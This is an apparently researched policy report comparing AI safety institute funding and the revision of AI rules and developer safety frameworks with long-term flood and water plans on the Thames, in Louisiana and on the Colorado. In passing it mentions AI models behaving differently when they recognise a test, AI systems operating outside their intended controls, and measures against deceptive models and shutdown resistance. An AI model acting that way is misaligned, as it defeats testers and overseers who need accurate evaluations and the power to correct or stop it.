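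The agency relies partly on others to fund its schemes. Under partnership funding, which the government introduced in 2011, the national grant for a scheme depended on its benefits, such as the number of homes it would protect. Councils, businesses and landowners had to provide the rest of the money. Some schemes were delayed for years because no local partner had the money.

New rules from April 2026 make the local share smaller and easier to predict. The government pays the first £3 million of an eligible scheme and 90% of the cost above that. For a £10 million scheme, it pays £3 million plus £6.3 million, and the partners pay £700,000.

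Riverside owners in much of London have to maintain their own flood walls, so the Environment Agency's accounts leave out part of the cost of protecting the Thames. Public budgets for AI governance can likewise understate the total cost, because regulators can make developers pay for tests and safeguards.

Even this arrangement covers only a small part of the Thames plan. The Treasury will hold several spending reviews before the 2050 deadline for raising the defences in inner London. The Environment Agency plans for 2100 with money that ministers promise a few years at a time. This works partly because floods are familiar, and a minister who cut the budget would be easy to blame after the next flood.

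### AISI's £60 million and an extra £120 million

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its budget is set further ahead than one might expect for a body without its own act of Parliament. According to DSIT (2025), the institute had £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year and would get £240 million over the following four years, or £60 million a year, to maintain its existing operations.

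That plan was a cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £56.5 million bought in 2026–27. Over the same years, AISI would probably have to test more capable AI models for more ways they could do harm.

The four-year figure could also change. DSIT calls its figures a guide and keeps the right to move money away from programmes that do not meet its expectations. It also agrees its funding with the Treasury and Parliament every year (DSIT, 2026). A minister could therefore shrink AISI without closing it or announcing a change of policy.

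In October 2026 ministers promised AISI an additional £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no number of years for the money. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reports a three-year term for another body in the same package, the AI Economics Institute, but none for AISI.

AISI's annual budget depends on how long the money has to last. If AISI spreads it evenly from April 2027 to March 2030, it will have about £100 million a year. If it spends the money in two years, it will have £120 million a year and then fall back to £60 million. An engineer deciding whether to leave a well-paid job for AISI would want to know which to expect.

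The increase followed several months of bad news, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Louisiana's coastal agency also owes its existence and much of its money to disasters. Governments often pay for protection after a scare, so it helps to have a plan ready, but relying on scares is a poor way to fund the work in the years between them.

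Other bodies received part of the new money. The Chancellor, John Healey, announced £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will look for AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to them (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). A separate £165 million will go to protection against biological threats, including £100 million for a new laboratory. AISI may find these bodies useful partners, but it will also have to compete with them for a small group of experts.

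### CAISSI's $10 million and the bill for $20 million

ABC News reported in November 2026 that the American center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. That comparison seems to leave out the extra £120 million, since AISI's £60 million alone was worth about $80 million at the late October exchange rate. If AISI spreads the extra money over three years, the American center will have about a thirteenth of AISI's annual budget.

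Congress has considered giving the federal AI security center more money. On June 25, 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew it, along with a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many specially recruited technical experts the center could employ.

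The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill, so the committee voted for an amount that both he and the bill's sponsor thought was too low. This tactic is sensible if a larger sum comes later.

Even if the bill became law, the center would not automatically receive $20 million. An authorisation sets out what Congress may give a federal agency, and appropriators then decide each year how much, if anything, the agency gets. For the 2026 financial year, Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million, so the center could receive less.

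By November the center's allocation was still $10 million. Any bill not enacted before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress may be more interested in AI legislation, but the center can't hire staff based on that possibility.

The bill could still be valuable without new money because it would establish the center in law. Successive administrations have changed the center's name and purpose. Under the bill, an administration that wanted to abolish it would need Congress to change the law. Congress could still deny the center the funding it needs.

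Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The amount depends on how many AI models it tests and how much staff time and computing power each test takes. Hypothetically, if it tests 24 models a year and each test takes ten people one month, it needs 20 person-years of work. At $300,000 a year for each person's pay and overheads, the staff cost $6 million. If each test also needs $250,000 of computing power, the total is $12 million.

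Suppose a proper test takes three months, because testers have to check whether the AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The staff cost would rise to $18 million and the total to $24 million. A $20 million budget would cover the short tests but not the long ones. Neither total includes research, standards or advice to other agencies. Congress could settle much of the budget argument by first deciding which AI models the center should test and how thoroughly.

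### The EU AI Office and experts whose employers pay

The European Commission gave its AI Office an initial budget of €46.5 million, and more than 125 people worked there in 2025. Only part of that money and staff goes to supervising developers, because the Office also supports AI research and European AI companies. A developer under investigation could easily assign more lawyers to the case than the Office has people working on it.

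The EU agrees a spending framework for seven years at a time, and the current one runs to the end of 2027. National governments and the European Parliament then settle each year's budget within that framework. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the AI Office has no financial incentive to punish companies, but it also can't use the fines to hire more investigators.

The AI Office has one advantage over AISI and CAISI because its duties are set by law and remain if its budget shrinks. Legislators can then see the gap between what they have told the Office to do and what they have funded. If ministers cut AISI's budget, they can cut its tasks at the same time without leaving a legal duty unmet.

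The standards body ISO gets most of its money from national members' fees and sales of standards. It runs the process but does not pay the experts who write the text. Their employers cover their salaries and travel to meetings, often for several years. The European committees writing standards for the AI Act work in broadly the same way.

Technology companies can afford to send several people to every meeting, while a small charity worried about discrimination by AI systems may struggle to send one. The EU subsidises some groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The engineers from large companies may be honest and often know the subject best, but a committee tends to hear most about the problems of those who can afford to attend.

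Committees that rely on employers to pay their experts find it hard to plan ahead. An employer that loses interest can move its expert to another project, and no public body has a duty to provide a replacement. NIST pays its own staff with taxpayers' money, so they can keep working on a guide that no company has asked for, as long as Congress continues the funding.

### Public budgets beside developers' spending

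The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, most of it on research and development. That is 700 times CAISSI's yearly budget and nearly 90 times AISI's £60 million. The estimate covers only one company and excludes salaries, and developers' spending has grown a great deal since.

People who want larger public budgets often cite such ratios. They show that a government institute can't outbid a developer for staff or repeat a large training run to check the company's claims about it. They also suggest that a developer could help an institute, or make it dependent, for relatively little money.

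The government is putting £100 million into a new British biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits for using their AI models. The companies' offer is close to AISI's entire planned base budget for four years, though the credits probably cost them less than their face value. The credits can be used only on the companies' own products, and a laboratory that builds its work around those products will find it harder to switch to others. AISI, which tests both companies' models, will not receive the credits, but ministers who value the donation may be less willing to quarrel with the companies.

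The ratios are not evidence that public bodies spend too little. An inspector needs less money than a builder, just as CPRA's planners need less than its construction crews. CPRA's draft plan for 2026 budgets $1.44 billion for construction and $14.6 million for the early planning of new projects, a ratio of almost 100 to 1. The planning figure leaves out $124 million for engineering and design, so it understates what CPRA spends on preparing projects.

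By that standard, AISI's budget does not look absurdly small beside OpenAI's spending on computing, and even a small agency can do a well-defined job. CAISSI's $10 million is harder to defend because of its long list of tasks, not because of the 700 to 1 ratio. The sponsor of the House bill thought even twice that amount would be too little for those tasks.

Developers can fund more safety work than any institute can, but they can easily withdraw their commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

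## Revision cycles: who reopens a plan, when and on what evidence

OpenAI promised a team four years of computing power, then disbanded it after ten months. Nobody outside the company had a set date for checking progress on the promise. A revision cycle provides such a date, though planners can also reopen a plan in other ways.

Suppose the committee for a school's summer fair has chosen the open field as the venue. It could agree to review the decision on June 1, whatever the weather, or to review it if the forecast shows rain. Or the head teacher could keep the right to change the venue.

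A fixed review date protects against neglect, because somebody has to look at the plan even in a quiet year. But a bad forecast may arrive just after the review. A trigger can reopen the plan then, provided the committee chose the right thing to measure. A trigger based on rain forecasts won't help if a burst pipe floods the field. A head teacher who can reopen the plan at any time can respond to the burst pipe at once, but can also move the fair for their own convenience.

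| Plan or rule | When someone must reopen it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Thames Estuary 2100 | Check every 5 years, update at least every 10 | Environment Agency, with its partners |
| Louisiana's master plan | When necessary, and at least every 6 years | CPRA's board, then legislators |
| Colorado rules of 2007 | They expired in 2026 | Interior Secretary |
| EU AI Act | Full evaluation by August 2029, then every 4 years | The Commission reports, EU legislators amend |
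| Frameworks under California's law | At least once a year | The developer |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Formal review by 2028 | NIST |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Within 5 years of publication in December 2023 | National standards bodies |

### The Thames: fixed heights and movable dates

The Environment Agency reviews the estuary every five years and updates its plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Aims and objectives* sets ten years as the maximum time between updates, so the agency can update the plan sooner.

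The five-year check covers ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the use of the Thames Barrier, people and property, erosion, habitat, the river's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flooding. Each has a use. For example, water readings go into the flood simulations, and habitat readings help determine how much new marsh the agency has to create.

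When the evidence changes, the agency usually keeps the planned height of the defences and changes the deadline for reaching it. If the sea rises faster than expected, the deadline moves earlier. This makes revision much easier, because engineers and landowners can prepare for defences of the same height whichever climate projection proves right.

The deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier depends on a limit of 50 closures a year, on average. Operators close the Barrier when they expect a tide too high for those walls. As the sea rises, they have to close it more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and for ships to pass. Analysts estimate when closures will reach the limit, and the owners have to raise the walls before then.

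This limit of 50 closures is the closest thing in the Thames plan to a trigger, but the Environment Agency acts on projected closures rather than waiting for the actual number to reach it. Waiting would be dangerous, since higher walls take years to plan and build. It would also be hard to tell when the limit had really been reached. Operators closed the Barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013 to 2014, mostly because of exceptional river flows, but up to mid-2020 they had closed it more than ten times in only two other years. A trigger based on a single year would have gone off in 2014, although the agency found no statistically significant increase in closures even by 2021.

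At the first five-year check, the Environment Agency left the plan unchanged. The sea had risen by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than planners had assumed but within the range they had allowed for. The agency lacked some of the evidence it needed for the check. It had no data on waves, could not measure recent changes in the mudflats and saltmarsh, and was still working out how to monitor land-use planning.

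### What the agency changed in 2023

The agency had better evidence for its ten-year review. The Met Office checked the work on water levels and river flows, and an advisory group that included members of the Climate Change Committee, the government's independent climate adviser, commented on the draft. The sea at Southend had risen by an average of 3.6 mm a year since 1990, compared with 1.4 mm a year since 1911. The agency adopted the highest scenario in the latest national projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100.

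From the new figures alone, it seemed that upstream walls would need raising earlier, but that the first work downstream could perhaps wait because the agency had lowered its estimate of present-day storm tides. The agency did more analysis before it changed any dates.

One of the new tools was a model of Barrier closures. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, explain that it simulates a range of outcomes from sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and forecast accuracy. It gives planners a minimum, maximum and average number of closures for future years. The results led the agency to bring the upstream deadline forward by 15 years.

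The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out the new dates:

| Task | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the end-of-century option | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The "end-of-century option" is whatever eventually takes over from the present Barrier. In 2012, planners preferred either an upgrade at Woolwich or a new barrier further downstream at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, so the agency kept all of them open, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach, and promised to reassess them by 2030. This leaves the agency less time to choose from a longer list, which is awkward but better than keeping a preference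 that the evidence no longer supports.

The cycle worked, but it ran slightly late. In 2021 the agency expected to publish the new plan in 2022, but it published the plan in April 2023. No law sets the timetable. The agency keeps to its cycle mainly because it has publicly promised to and its many partners expect it to.

The next check, the 15-year monitoring review, was planned for 2025. The Environment Agency published a non-technical summary on August 6, 2026. A five-year check can move the deadlines, but the plan does not need a full update until 2033.

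### A Barrier that may wear out early

Later that month, the Financial Times reported that Environment Agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). That could upset the schedule. Operators are using the gates more than the agency had anticipated, and closures may reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

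A replacement could take as long as 30 years to build. The 2023 plan barely allows for this, since a choice in 2040 would then produce a new barrier in 2070. But the agency would have to choose by 2030 to have one by 2060, and should have chosen in 2020 to have one by 2050. The work might take less than 30 years, but the 2040 deadline looks much tighter than it did.

The officials put the cost at £20 billion or more. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, compares this with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. Some people inside the agency also doubt that enough landowners will cooperate for the upstream work to succeed. That work is supposed to reduce the use of the Barrier, so if it were delayed, the gates would wear out faster.

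The official date for the replacement is still 2070. The Barrier's designers expected it to last until 2030, and the agency later added 40 years, so monitoring can move a date later as well as earlier. The agency can change the date again without waiting for 2033. Whether it does so soon will be a better test of the revision cycle than the 2023 update, because an earlier date would be very expensive.

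### Louisiana: from five years to six

Louisiana's legislature lengthened CPRA's planning cycle from five years to six in 2018, after considering a bill to shorten it. State senator Chabert's *Senate Bill No. 432* (2018) originally proposed a new master plan at least every four years. A Senate committee changed four years to six, according to the later text of the bill. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 244 (SB 432)* (2018) shows that the six-year version became law and kept the 2017 plan in force through the 2023 financial year. The next plan is therefore due in 2029.

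The longer interval is defensible. CPRA was already asking the public for project ideas for the 2029 plan in 2025, and Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Restoring Louisiana’s Coast* gives October 17 of that year as the end of the first round. The second round was planned for 2026. The agency then has to compare and simulate the proposals and hold hearings. With a four-year cycle, it would have had to start collecting ideas for each plan within months of finishing the last one.

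However, some of the evidence is several years old by the time legislators vote, and the plan may then last another six years. Louisiana partly makes up for this with an annual plan. CPRA's board must submit one by the fifteenth day of each regular legislative session, with funding projections for at least three years. If legislators have not rejected it by July 1, the board goes ahead. The statute, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Coastal protection annual plans; development; priorities* (2018), also requires the board to carry out the projects in the plan's order of priority.

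The master plan lists the projects worth building over 50 years, and CPRA uses the annual plan to choose which of them to pay for next. If oil revenue is low one year, CPRA can delay a marsh project without rerunning the whole coastal simulation.

The statute also requires the board to revise the master plan "when necessary", even before the six years are up. The law sets no measured threshold for "necessary", such as a certain loss of land, so this clause is not a trigger. Politicians can also intervene between plans. Governor Landry's administration cancelled the two river diversions in 2025, two years into the six-year cycle.

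### The Colorado: what an expiry date forced

The 2007 rules for operating the Colorado River's reservoirs ran only through 2026. An expiry date puts more pressure on officials than a review date, because a review can end with the plan unchanged. If officials had done nothing, the 2007 rules would have lapsed and older, much looser arrangements would have applied again.

Reclamation simulated that fallback as its No Action option, in which Lake Powell stayed above 3,500 feet in only 4% of futures. Each of the seven states therefore knew that refusing to agree would not preserve the existing rules. The date also set Reclamation's timetable, because it had to publish a draft study, collect comments and finish the final study early enough for the Secretary to decide before October 1, 2026. When the states missed their deadlines, Interior had a reason to act without them and had to do so before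 that date.

The rules changed during this period. They required the Secretary to begin a formal review by the end of 2020, but the seven states agreed on extra drought measures in 2019 because the reservoirs were falling faster than the negotiators of 2007 had expected. Interior made further temporary changes in 2024. Both sets of changes were responses to a crisis rather than part of a regular cycle, but they kept the system operating until the expiry date forced a broader decision.

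The deadline could force a decision, but it couldn't make the states agree. It also came after the thinnest snowpack on record, when every state had the most to lose by making concessions. In a wet year the negotiators might have been more generous, though they might also have agreed to rules that were too weak for the next drought. The framework that replaced the old rules has a ten-year term and two-year guidelines, so officials will return to negotiations much sooner than they did after 2007.

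### Review dates in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no expiry date. If nobody amends it, it stays in force as written. Article 112 instead gives the European Commission a series of review dates:

- Once a year, the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.
- By August 2, 2028, it must evaluate how well the AI Office is working, including whether the Office has enough powers and resources.
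- By August 2, 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole.

Changing the law in response to a report would require the Commission to propose an amendment and the European Parliament and national governments to pass it. The original Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. If the 2029 report led to an amendment that took as long, the new rules would arrive near the end of 2032.

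The Commission can change some details more quickly. It can adjust the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk through a *delegated act*, a measure that the Commission writes itself and that Parliament or the governments can block. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary but sets no date.

Much of the practical detail for developers is in a separate code of practice, which experts wrote for the AI Office and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must have their own safety framework and assess whether it is still adequate at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that something has seriously undermined it. They must show the AI Office each update, which needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

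The early assessment resembles a trigger, but it depends on the company noticing a problem and judging it serious, not on a measured value. This is still better than a bare right to edit a document, because the AI Office can compare successive versions and ask about the differences. The code itself has a looser revision cycle, since under the Act the AI Office need only encourage its revision "as appropriate".

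Legislators can also reopen the Act at any time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's main duties, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. This was less than 16 months after the Act entered into force and long before its first big review.

### California's yearly update

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The one-year review interval is shorter than any in the three water plans.

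But the law sets few requirements for the review. The developer reviews its own framework and can conclude that nothing needs to change. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. A developer in California needs nobody's approval to drop a test, whereas Louisiana's board can't drop a project from the coastal plan without hearings and the approval of legislators.

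OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the document that covers its legal duties, so it may be able to revise that framework without following the state's rules. The attorney general would probably have to test this in court.

California's Department of Technology must also advise legislators every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. This is a sensible precaution because the law's computing threshold could become outdated if developers learn to build dangerous AI models with less computing power.

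### How a standard gets written, and why it takes years

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Like other ISO standards, it went through several rounds of drafting and voting. A simplified version of the process looks like this:

1. A national standards body or a committee proposes a new standard, and the committee's members usually have 12 weeks to vote on the idea.
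2. A working group of experts writes a draft. This stage has no natural end, because the experts have to agree on what the standard should cover and what its terms mean.
3. The full committee has about 8 weeks to comment on the draft, and the group works through the comments one by one.
4. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote on a revised draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.
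5. If the draft still needs technical changes, there is a final vote of 8 weeks before publication.

ISO's voting and comment periods add up to about 40 weeks, not counting the time needed to draft text and answer objections. ISO usually allows up to three years for the whole process. The experts also have other jobs, so a committee can't simply ask them to work faster.

The process is slow so that each country's experts have time to object, which makes a company in Japan or a regulator in Brazil more likely to trust the text. If a few engineers from one large developer wrote the standard in a month, it would be more up to date, but competitors would reasonably suspect that it favoured that developer's way of working.

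ISO's members must review each standard within five years of publication and vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so its review is due by the end of 2028. A decision to revise it would start a new drafting project. If that took three years, companies might be using the 2023 text until 2031.

This matters less than it might seem, because ISO/IEC 42001 mostly covers management. It requires a company to assess its risks, assign responsibility, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results at planned intervals. These requirements go out of date slowly. The company has to fill in the parts that go out of date quickly, such as which dangerous abilities to test for, and the standard sets no numerical threshold at which the company must stop selling a product.

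NIST took a similar approach with the AI Risk Management Framework. It published version 1.0 in January 2023 and expected to hold a formal review, with input from people who work with AI, no later than 2028. In July 2024 it added a "profile" for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, without rewriting the framework. The framework is still open to political pressure between reviews. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, a request unrelated to the scheduled review.

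The European standards have to be more rigorous than either of these documents because they support a law. Once the Commission cites a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, so vague advice about good management would not be enough.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that date and then a later one in August. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, which included letting a standard skip the final vote and be published if the main vote was positive. They hoped to have the key standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

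By then most of the high-risk duties would already have applied for several months under the Act's original date of August 2, 2026. The Commission has proposed postponing the duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It is reasonable not to fine companies for failing to meet standards that don't exist yet. But postponement also gives companies that dislike the duties a reason to work slowly on the committees that write the standards, since late standards can delay the law.

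### What developers tightened and loosened

Developers can revise their safety frameworks much faster than a committee can revise a standard. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

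| Developer and version | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Clearer thresholds and internal reviews | Routine tests about every six months, previously three |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A further threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | | Security standard no longer covers the most sophisticated insiders |
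| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public risk reports every three to six months and a safety roadmap | The promise to pause on its own if safeguards fall behind |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Written reports on whether safeguards are sufficient | Persuasion as a tracked danger; requirements can fall if a rival releases a risky model |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Security levels and measures against deceptive AI models | |
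| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation, resistance to shutdown, and some internal uses | |

Counting additions is a poor way to judge these changes, because a longer framework isn't necessarily stricter. Anthropic's May 2025 revision changed only a few words of a security standard, but it came about a week before the company first applied that standard, to Claude Opus 4. The company may have been right that stopping every sophisticated insider was unrealistic, but the public learned that the requirement was too demanding only when Anthropic was about to have to meet it.

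The February 2026 change was much bigger. The original policy committed Anthropic to stop training more powerful AI models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the strictest measures into the second group. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

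OpenAI's 2025 revision has a similar clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk AI model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind also warns in its framework that one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not adopt them.

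The argument has some force. A reservoir manager who saves water gains little if the next user downstream takes it all. But the clauses work in the opposite direction to the Thames rules, which bring forward the deadline for higher walls when the outlook for sea level worsens. Under these frameworks, a careless company increases the danger and also gives its rivals a reason to lower their requirements, and each company can cite the others to justify doing so.

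Nobody outside the companies had to approve any of these versions. Anthropic's policy calls for the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is more demanding than approval by an executive. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions on safety, and Google DeepMind relies on internal safety councils.

The freedom to revise at will has also made some frameworks stricter. OpenAI banned live internet access in frontier training within weeks of the September incident, when a standards committee would probably still have been voting on whether to start a revision. But the company can lift the ban just as quickly if it later finds it too burdensome.

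### How stale a plan gets in five years

A revision cycle that suits a river may be much too slow for AI. One way to compare the two is by how much the conditions planners monitor change between revisions.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the cybersecurity ability of AI models partly by the length of the tasks they can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI found it unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

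These figures come from a narrow set of tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's conditions, which include an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes.

The arithmetic is simple:

number of doublings = months between revisions ÷ months per doubling

growth = 2 to the power of the number of doublings

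The table uses both of AISI's estimates and a round figure of four months, which is slightly faster than the February estimate and allows for the two later models. The growth is in brackets.

| Time between revisions | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 (3 times) | 2.6 (6 times) | 3 (8 times) |
| 5 years | 7.5 (180 times) | 12.8 (7,000 times) | 15 (33,000 times) |
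| 6 years | 9 (512 times) | 15.3 (41,000 times) | 18 (262,000 times) |

The lower rows show only how out of date a plan would be if the trend continued and nobody reopened the plan. They are not forecasts. If an AI model could complete one-hour tasks today, after 15 doublings it could complete tasks of about 33,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work. Few cybersecurity tasks are that long, and the trend could slow down or speed up well before then.

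At the rate measured at Southend between 1990 and 2018, the sea level on the Thames would rise 18 mm in five years. *The State Of The Thames Report*, by the conservation charity ZSL, gives a faster average of 5 mm a year around Tower Bridge since 1993, which would add 25 mm. The planners originally assumed a rise of 90 cm by 2100. The sea rises only 2% or 3% of that in five years, so a five-year interval between checks is quite adequate.

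The comparison exaggerates the difference in danger. A rise in sea level increases flood risk fairly directly, but an AI model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not eight times as harmful, partly because defenders can use it too.

Plans also go out of date because people learn more, even when the world has barely changed. At the Southend rate, the sea rose only about 4 cm between the 2012 and 2023 Thames plans, but the agency still moved the upstream deadline by 15 years. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by about 40% in three months. In November 2025, someone making a one-year plan would have expected the length of tasks to triple. By February, they would have expected it to grow sixfold.

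To allow no more than one doubling between revisions, planners would have to reopen an AI plan every four or five months. ISO's voting and comment periods alone last about 40 weeks, long enough for two doublings. Yearly reviews, such as California's, allow nearly three. But rewriting every rule every few months would be a bad idea, because companies need time to build what a rule requires and officials need time to find out whether it worked.

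The water agencies avoid some of this difficulty by revising different parts of a plan on different schedules. The height of a Thames wall can stay the same for decades while its deadline moves, and Louisiana changes its spending every year without redoing its 50-year analysis. AI rules could similarly keep the duty to test fixed while updating the list of tests several times a year. If Anthropic's risk reports appear every four months or so, they are frequent enough to keep up with AISI's estimate, but Anthropic itself decides whether to keep publishing them.

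## Whether the four conditions explain what the water plans achieved

Writers cite the three water agencies because they admire the agencies' plans, which makes it hard to tell why the plans worked. Agencies whose plans failed may also have met the four conditions, but a study of only successful agencies would miss them. The four conditions therefore may not explain why the three agencies' plans succeeded.

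Some of the admiration also comes from interested parties, though it may be deserved. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme* describes the Thames plan as "internationally recognised as a leading example of climate change adaptation". Restore the Mississippi River Delta, which campaigns for coastal restoration, makes a similar claim for Louisiana's plan.

Three successes are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, even if every agency met all four, and not every agency does. For example, no act of Parliament requires the Thames plan by name.

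A condition is necessary if no plan succeeds without it, so one clear success without it shows that it isn't necessary. A condition that isn't necessary can still help, and it probably does if plans with similar analysis do worse without it or fail at the very point where it is missing. The four conditions are not sufficient if a plan fails in an agency that meets all of them.

### The Army Corps' 27 alternatives

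In November 2005, less than three months after Hurricane Katrina, Congress ordered a study of how to protect south Louisiana from a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind. It gave the job to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's levees. Louisiana was setting up CPRA at about the same time, so two public bodies planned for the same coast.

The Corps had analytical skill. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed a draft in 2008 and called some of the methods innovative, including those for estimating the probability of storm surges and for scoring plans on several criteria at once.

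Yet the Corps' 2009 report set out 27 alternatives without naming a preferred one, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane Protection for New Orleans Debated*. It had no long-term plan for the whole coast and no list of urgent first steps. In its second review, the National Research Council called these omissions "substantial shortcomings". The state had published its first master plan two years before the Corps' report.

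One explanation is that the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers did roughly what Congress had asked. Congress told it to present a "full range" of measures and submit technical reports, according to its *Louisiana Coastal Protection and Restoration (LACPR) Final Technical Report*. Louisiana's board, by contrast, must submit a plan that legislators can accept or reject, and a list of 27 possibilities would not meet that duty.

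Money probably mattered too. Congress paid for the whole study but provided no money to build what the Corps might recommend. In the same years, the Corps was spending more than $14 billion on stronger levees and floodwalls around New Orleans, which Congress had separately authorised and funded. It could evidently act quickly when it had both orders and money to build.

The Corps lacked a clear duty to choose a plan, but the study also had faults that a stronger mandate might not have fixed. The reviewers found that the Corps had applied its scoring method so badly that the results could not support a preferred plan, or even the rankings in the report. They also found little coordination between the Corps and the state, although Congress had asked for it.

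The simulation models are a less likely explanation. The state's 2007 plan and a Corps study of the coast finished in 2004 used the same fairly simple models to forecast the effects of restoration projects. Good forecasts also did not guarantee that a project would be built. In 2007 Congress authorised a medium-sized river diversion at Myrtle Grove for $278.3 million, according to ENR's *Louisiana Pulls Plug on $3B Sediment Diversion Project*. Eighteen years later, CPRA was proposing to revive it.

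### A Colorado study that ended without a decision

The Bureau of Reclamation's own 2012 study of supply and demand on the Colorado River is a closer comparison. The agency tested combinations of measures against many possible futures. It already had a river model, dams and a legal duty to plan, but it had no decision to make at the end of the study and did not choose a course of action.

The analysis for the 2026 rules did lead to a decision. The agency and the river were the same, and although the methods had improved, the most obvious difference was that the 2007 rules were about to expire. This suggests that a general duty to plan may achieve little until someone has to decide by a particular date.

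The comparison isn't perfect, because the reservoirs were also much fuller in 2012. Officials who see no immediate danger have less reason to make farmers and cities use less water, with or without a deadline.

### Mid-Barataria: $618 million spent and no diversion

Louisiana's coastal programme met all four conditions in 2025, at least on paper, and the state still cancelled its biggest project. The Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion would have let muddy water from the Mississippi flow through gates into the Barataria Basin, where the mud would settle and rebuild the marsh. The project had been part of the state's plans since 2007, and construction began in 2023.

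That year the trustees who control the oil spill money approved a budget of $2.26 billion, but the expected cost then rose to about $3 billion. On July 17, 2025, CPRA and the trustees ended the project and cut the budget to the $618.52 million they had already paid out, according to CPRA's *State, Louisiana Trustee Implementation Group Announce Termination of Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Funding* (2025). Biz New Orleans reported that CPRA later gave up a second diversion, Mid-Breton, after spending about $70 million on it.

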